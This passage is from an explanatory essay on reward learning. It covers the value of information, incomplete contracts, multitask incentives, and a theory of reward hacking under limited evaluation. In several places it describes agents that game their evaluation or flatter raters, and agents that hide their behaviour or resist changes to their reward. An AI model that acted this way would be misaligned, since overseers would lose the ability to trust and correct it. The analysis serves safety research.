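| Uniform error | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Localised error | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Cost of search | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |

The first round is still worthwhile in both cases, but whether a second is worthwhile depends on how people respond to it. If they keep optimisation at its original level throughout, the second round reduces the two losses from a combined 3 points to 1.5, which justifies its cost of 1 point. If they respond to it by optimising harder, the losses fall only to 2.25 points, so the round costs more than it gains.

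Suppose a method that needs no exact reward loses 5 points of performance and carries no risk of disaster. It is better than using the original function (6 points lost) or doing one round of search followed by harder optimisation (5.5), but worse than one round of search with optimisation held constant (4).

When a search halves the chance of a localised error, it reduces the risk only if the agent's chance of finding the error less than doubles. Designers can help ensure this by deciding, before they see the new test score, how hard the agent will optimise. The example leaves out the extra value that harder optimisation may bring, which could justify some added risk. It also relies on the 10% chance that tests have missed an error, which designers can rarely estimate.

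### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is the expected result of acting after learning something, minus the expected result of acting without learning it. It can be zero even when the information removes a lot of uncertainty.

Suppose the tidying robot doesn't know whether its owners value a clear table at 1 point or 2, with both equally likely. Asking would remove one bit of uncertainty, but the answer is worth nothing because the robot will clear the table either way. There is also a 10% chance that the owners want to keep some old newspapers. Throwing the newspapers away earns 1 point if the owners don't want them and loses 20 if they do, so without asking, the robot should leave them alone and earn 0. If it asks, it can throw them away in nine cases out of ten and earn 0.9 points on average. This answer is worth up to 0.9 points, even though it removes only about 0.47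 bits of uncertainty.

A learner trying to recover the exact reward function will therefore request more information than an agent needs to act well. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of states that the agent already knows to avoid. The learner may still request demonstrations to find out exactly how bad these states are, which is unnecessary if it only has to act well. The exact function is still worth having when it is itself the object of study, as in research on animal behaviour.

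Designers often have to choose what kind of evidence to collect before they know what it will show. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes judging each kind by its least helpful possible result and choosing the one for which that result most reduces the worst-case error in the intended use.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that estimates the value of a question before asking it (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*). The assistant uses a language model to guess several things the user might want, and weights the guesses by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers and estimates how good its next action would be after each one. It asks only if the expected benefit, minus the burden on the user, is greater than the value of acting at once.

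In household planning tasks, this assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It even did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, it often calculated that asking first was not worthwhile. But language models played the users, and the assistant assigns no value to asking about something that none of its guesses includes, such as newspapers, even if it matters to the user.

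Waiting can also provide information. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, study an agent that must move towards one of two rewards, knowing the value of one and learning about the other through noisy observations. They show that delaying the choice is often best, especially if the rewards are hard to tell apart at first and the penalty for waiting is small. For some of these problems, they also derive conditions under which the agent can tell in advance that observations after a certain time will make no difference.

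### Why people leave contracts incomplete

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would state what a worker or supplier receives for every action in every possible situation, much as an exact reward function would for an AI agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that people routinely find such contracts impossible to write because they can't foresee every situation, working out terms takes time, and courts can't verify some facts. Reward designers face similar limits, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

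People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. If they expect to know more later, they may prefer to renegotiate then or let a court fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same choice for AI designers, who can develop a more complete reward function now or put off some decisions until they learn more.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to let AI systems draw on such outside norms. They think writing the norms into the reward function is as impossible as writing a complete contract. The right action might change, for example, if the boxes held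 urgently needed medical equipment or the vase were sacred. If they are right, designers should put more effort into helping a system interpret gaps and less into closing every gap in advance.

Tirole (2009), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, models how much thought people put into a contract before signing it. A buyer and a seller start from a standard design. With probability ρ this design is wrong, and then it is worth Δ less to the buyer than the right one. They can switch to the right design later at an adjustment cost a, which is less than Δ. Before signing, the buyer can pay to think about possible problems, and discovers an existing problem with probability b. For the two of them together, the buyer should keep thinking until

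marginal cost of raising b = ρ × a

The size of the mistake, Δ, does not appear because they will correct a wrong design anyway, so foresight saves them only the cost of the correction. Suppose ρ is 20%, Δ is 10 and a is 1. Raising b by ten percentage points is then worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02. If they couldn't correct the design later, it would be worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2.

Buyers may think more than this formula recommends, because a seller can charge extra for a later change. A buyer who finds the problem early avoids the charge, but this only moves money from the seller to the buyer. If the buyer has enough bargaining power for the two to reach a deal reliably, Tirole shows that the buyer thinks too much whenever

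Δ × (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρb) > a

With the numbers above, the left side is at least 8 and the right side is 1, so the buyer overspends. If a correction costs nearly as much as the mistake, the buyer instead thinks too little, because the seller gets part of the benefit.

Only part of this applies to reward functions. Designers can change the rewards of today's AI systems without paying the systems, so they don't have this reason to overspend. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may one day have to "buy out" a powerful system that would otherwise resist a change. But Tirole's rule about foresight still applies: when designers can correct a mistake, preventing it is worth only as much as avoiding the correction and any harm done before it.

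### Measuring some tasks and not others

A more accurate measure of one part of a job can make overall performance worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be better than performance pay even when good measures of some tasks are available and workers respond strongly to incentives. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete for the same attention.

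Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours on skills that the test covers and t₂ hours on other skills, and students gain √t₁ + √t₂. On a fixed wage, the teacher spends 5 hours on each, and students gain about 4.5. A bonus for test scores moves all the time to tested skills. If the teacher still works 10 hours, students gain only about 3.2. The teacher would have to work 20 hours for students to gain as much as before.

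Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. Designers can easily measure a car's speed but not how well it cooperates with other drivers, so they may have to reward speed less accurately than they could. If further search improves only the part of the reward function that is easiest to measure, it can therefore be harmful even when it corrects an error.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers can use restrictions in place of rewards. When an employer can't measure someone's work well, it makes more sense to limit what else that person can do during working hours. They recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. AI designers could similarly use strong optimisation for tasks with reliable checks and a more limited agent for the rest. But the teacher on a fixed wage cares about teaching to some extent, while an AI agent without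 a reward has only the motives it acquired from its other training.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI systems. They describe an agent's work by N qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, of which an evaluation covers only K. The agent divides limited effort among them. If people give quality i a weight of wᵢ and the evaluation gives it rᵢ, the agent acts as if its weight were

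λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if not

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the evaluation, rather than what people want, drives the agent. Dividing this weight by wᵢ gives what Wang and Huang call a *distortion index*. It is lowest for the qualities that the evaluation leaves out, and they prove that the agent puts too little effort into these when the returns to effort follow the same curve for every quality. The overall result is always worse than the best possible.

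Economists already knew the general result. Wang and Huang add that designers of AI systems can often inspect a reward model and calculate its weights, so they can estimate before deployment which qualities an agent will neglect. These estimates could help them decide where to search next. For example, if raters reward pleasing answers more than people would want on reflection, the index predicts that the agent will flatter.

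The proof shows that the loss is always above zero, but the loss may still be small, which matters when deciding whether to stop searching. Suppose two qualities are equally important, each has a value equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one of them, with the correct weight. At λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the evaluated quality and loses about 5% of the best possible value. The loss is about 0.1% at λ = 0.1 and about 23% at λ = 0.9.

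The result also depends on the evaluation giving some qualities no weight at all. In Wang and Huang's model, what people want is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, so an evaluation that reported this number would cause no distortion. This contradicts their argument that a single overall score can't solve the problem because it has only one dimension, and it means the difficulty is in finding the right number.

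Their claim about agents that use tools is more striking. Each pair of tools can interact, so 10 tools may give up to 55 qualities to check (10 for the tools and 45 for the pairs), while 100 tools may give 5,050. If designers can afford five checks per tool, they cover 91% of the qualities with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking grows without limit as agents get more tools. The proof relies on distortion always rising as coverage falls, but their theorem about distortion does not establish this. In the square-root example with λ = 0.5, it depends on how designers weight what they can check:

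| Share of qualities covered | Value lost if each covered quality keeps its correct weight | Value lost if the covered qualities take over the weight of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

The losses in the middle column shrink because an agent that neglects almost everything equally still divides its effort in nearly the right proportions. If designers instead put all the weight on the few qualities they can measure, the loss approaches 100%.

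Wang and Huang report no experiments. Flattery and overlong answers fit their theory, but researchers had already documented both, so they are weak tests of it. A better test, which they propose for future work, would be to give the same model more and more tools and measure qualities the evaluation doesn't cover. They also conjecture, with only a partial argument, that beyond some level of capability agents will start producing work that is harder to evaluate, and that making them more capable could then make results worse.

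### Irreversible harm, correction and rivalry

Tirole's rule explains why the best stopping point depends on whether people can correct a mistake later. In the illustration at the start of this section, a localised error caused the loss of all 100 points. Suppose people instead notice it after losing 5 points and correct the reward function. A 2% chance of finding the error then means an average loss of 0.1 points, and a 2.5% chance means 0.125, so the effect of overconfidence almost disappears. The uniform error still matters, but designers can stop searching sooner and learn about the remaining errors from use.

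Using an agent can also reveal errors that no search beforehand would have found, because the agent meets situations nobody thought to test. Designers can start it on tasks whose effects they can undo and give it more freedom as they correct its reward. This works only if people notice the errors and the agent doesn't hide its behaviour or block the changes. If the harm would be permanent, it is much more valuable to search further before using the agent and to use a method that keeps it away from untested states.

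Competition, by contrast, leads developers to stop searching earlier. Suppose a developer loses an extra 1.5 points with each round of search because rivals may win its customers in the meantime, bringing the total loss per round to 2.5 points. With optimisation held constant, the first round is still worthwhile because it gains 3 points, but the second gains only 1.5, so the developer stops a round earlier than it otherwise would. Most of the lost business is not a loss to society, because the rivals serve those customers instead. Competing developers will therefore tend to stop too early, even before we count the harm that their mistakes do to other people. Rivalry also tempts them to optimise harder once a test score improves. However, if a careful developer's delay only lets a rival deploy a worse reward function first, the delay may increase the total risk.

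Tirole finds that competition before a contract doesn't necessarily reduce how much thought people put into it. But his model covers sellers competing for one buyer, not developers racing to release a product.

### Four research priorities

Skalse gives priority to the theory of reward learning. The questions in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* include which learning methods are guaranteed to reach a good enough reward function, and how best to optimise one whose error has a known limit. With answers, designers could replace some of the invented numbers in a decision like the one above with proven bounds. Skalse thought that with more attention, researchers could develop a mathematical theory of outer alignment in perhaps one to three years. Skalse also thinks researchers should probably give up on inverse reinforcement learning if slight errors in the model of human behaviour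 can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The agenda does not address inner alignment, which Skalse accepts may be the bigger problem.

Byrnes wants researchers to invent new kinds of reward function. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he complains that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He proposes studying the innate drives behind human compassion, which he regards in *Reward Function Design* as apparent proof that suitable reward functions exist. He thinks this theoretical work has to come before any large automated search, because a search can't succeed if every candidate function leads to a dangerous agent. He adds that it would be good to know if no suitable reward function exists. Such a result would have a high value of information, since developers could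 then stop searching and build something else.

Turner would stop searching for objectives that withstand any amount of optimisation and instead study what models learn from their rewards. Byrnes partly agrees. In a comment on *Reward Function Design*, he asks why designers who could write an agent's ideal motivation perfectly in code would need a reward function at all, since they could put that motivation directly into the agent's planner. But Turner's programme still lacks a way to predict what training will produce.

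Marklund and colleagues conclude that avoiding catastrophe requires limiting the capabilities of an agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes. In the illustration, limiting capabilities would make the agent less likely to find a localised error, and nobody would need to find the error first. They contrast such objectives with ones that judge an agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. They also hope their model will help researchers recognise methods that work in a particular experiment but would fail with more capable systems.

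The value of each programme depends partly on what developers build. Byrnes's work matters most if powerful agents learn mainly by reinforcement. Limits on capability could help with any kind of agent, but only while developers comply with them. Competition gives each developer a reason to exceed them.
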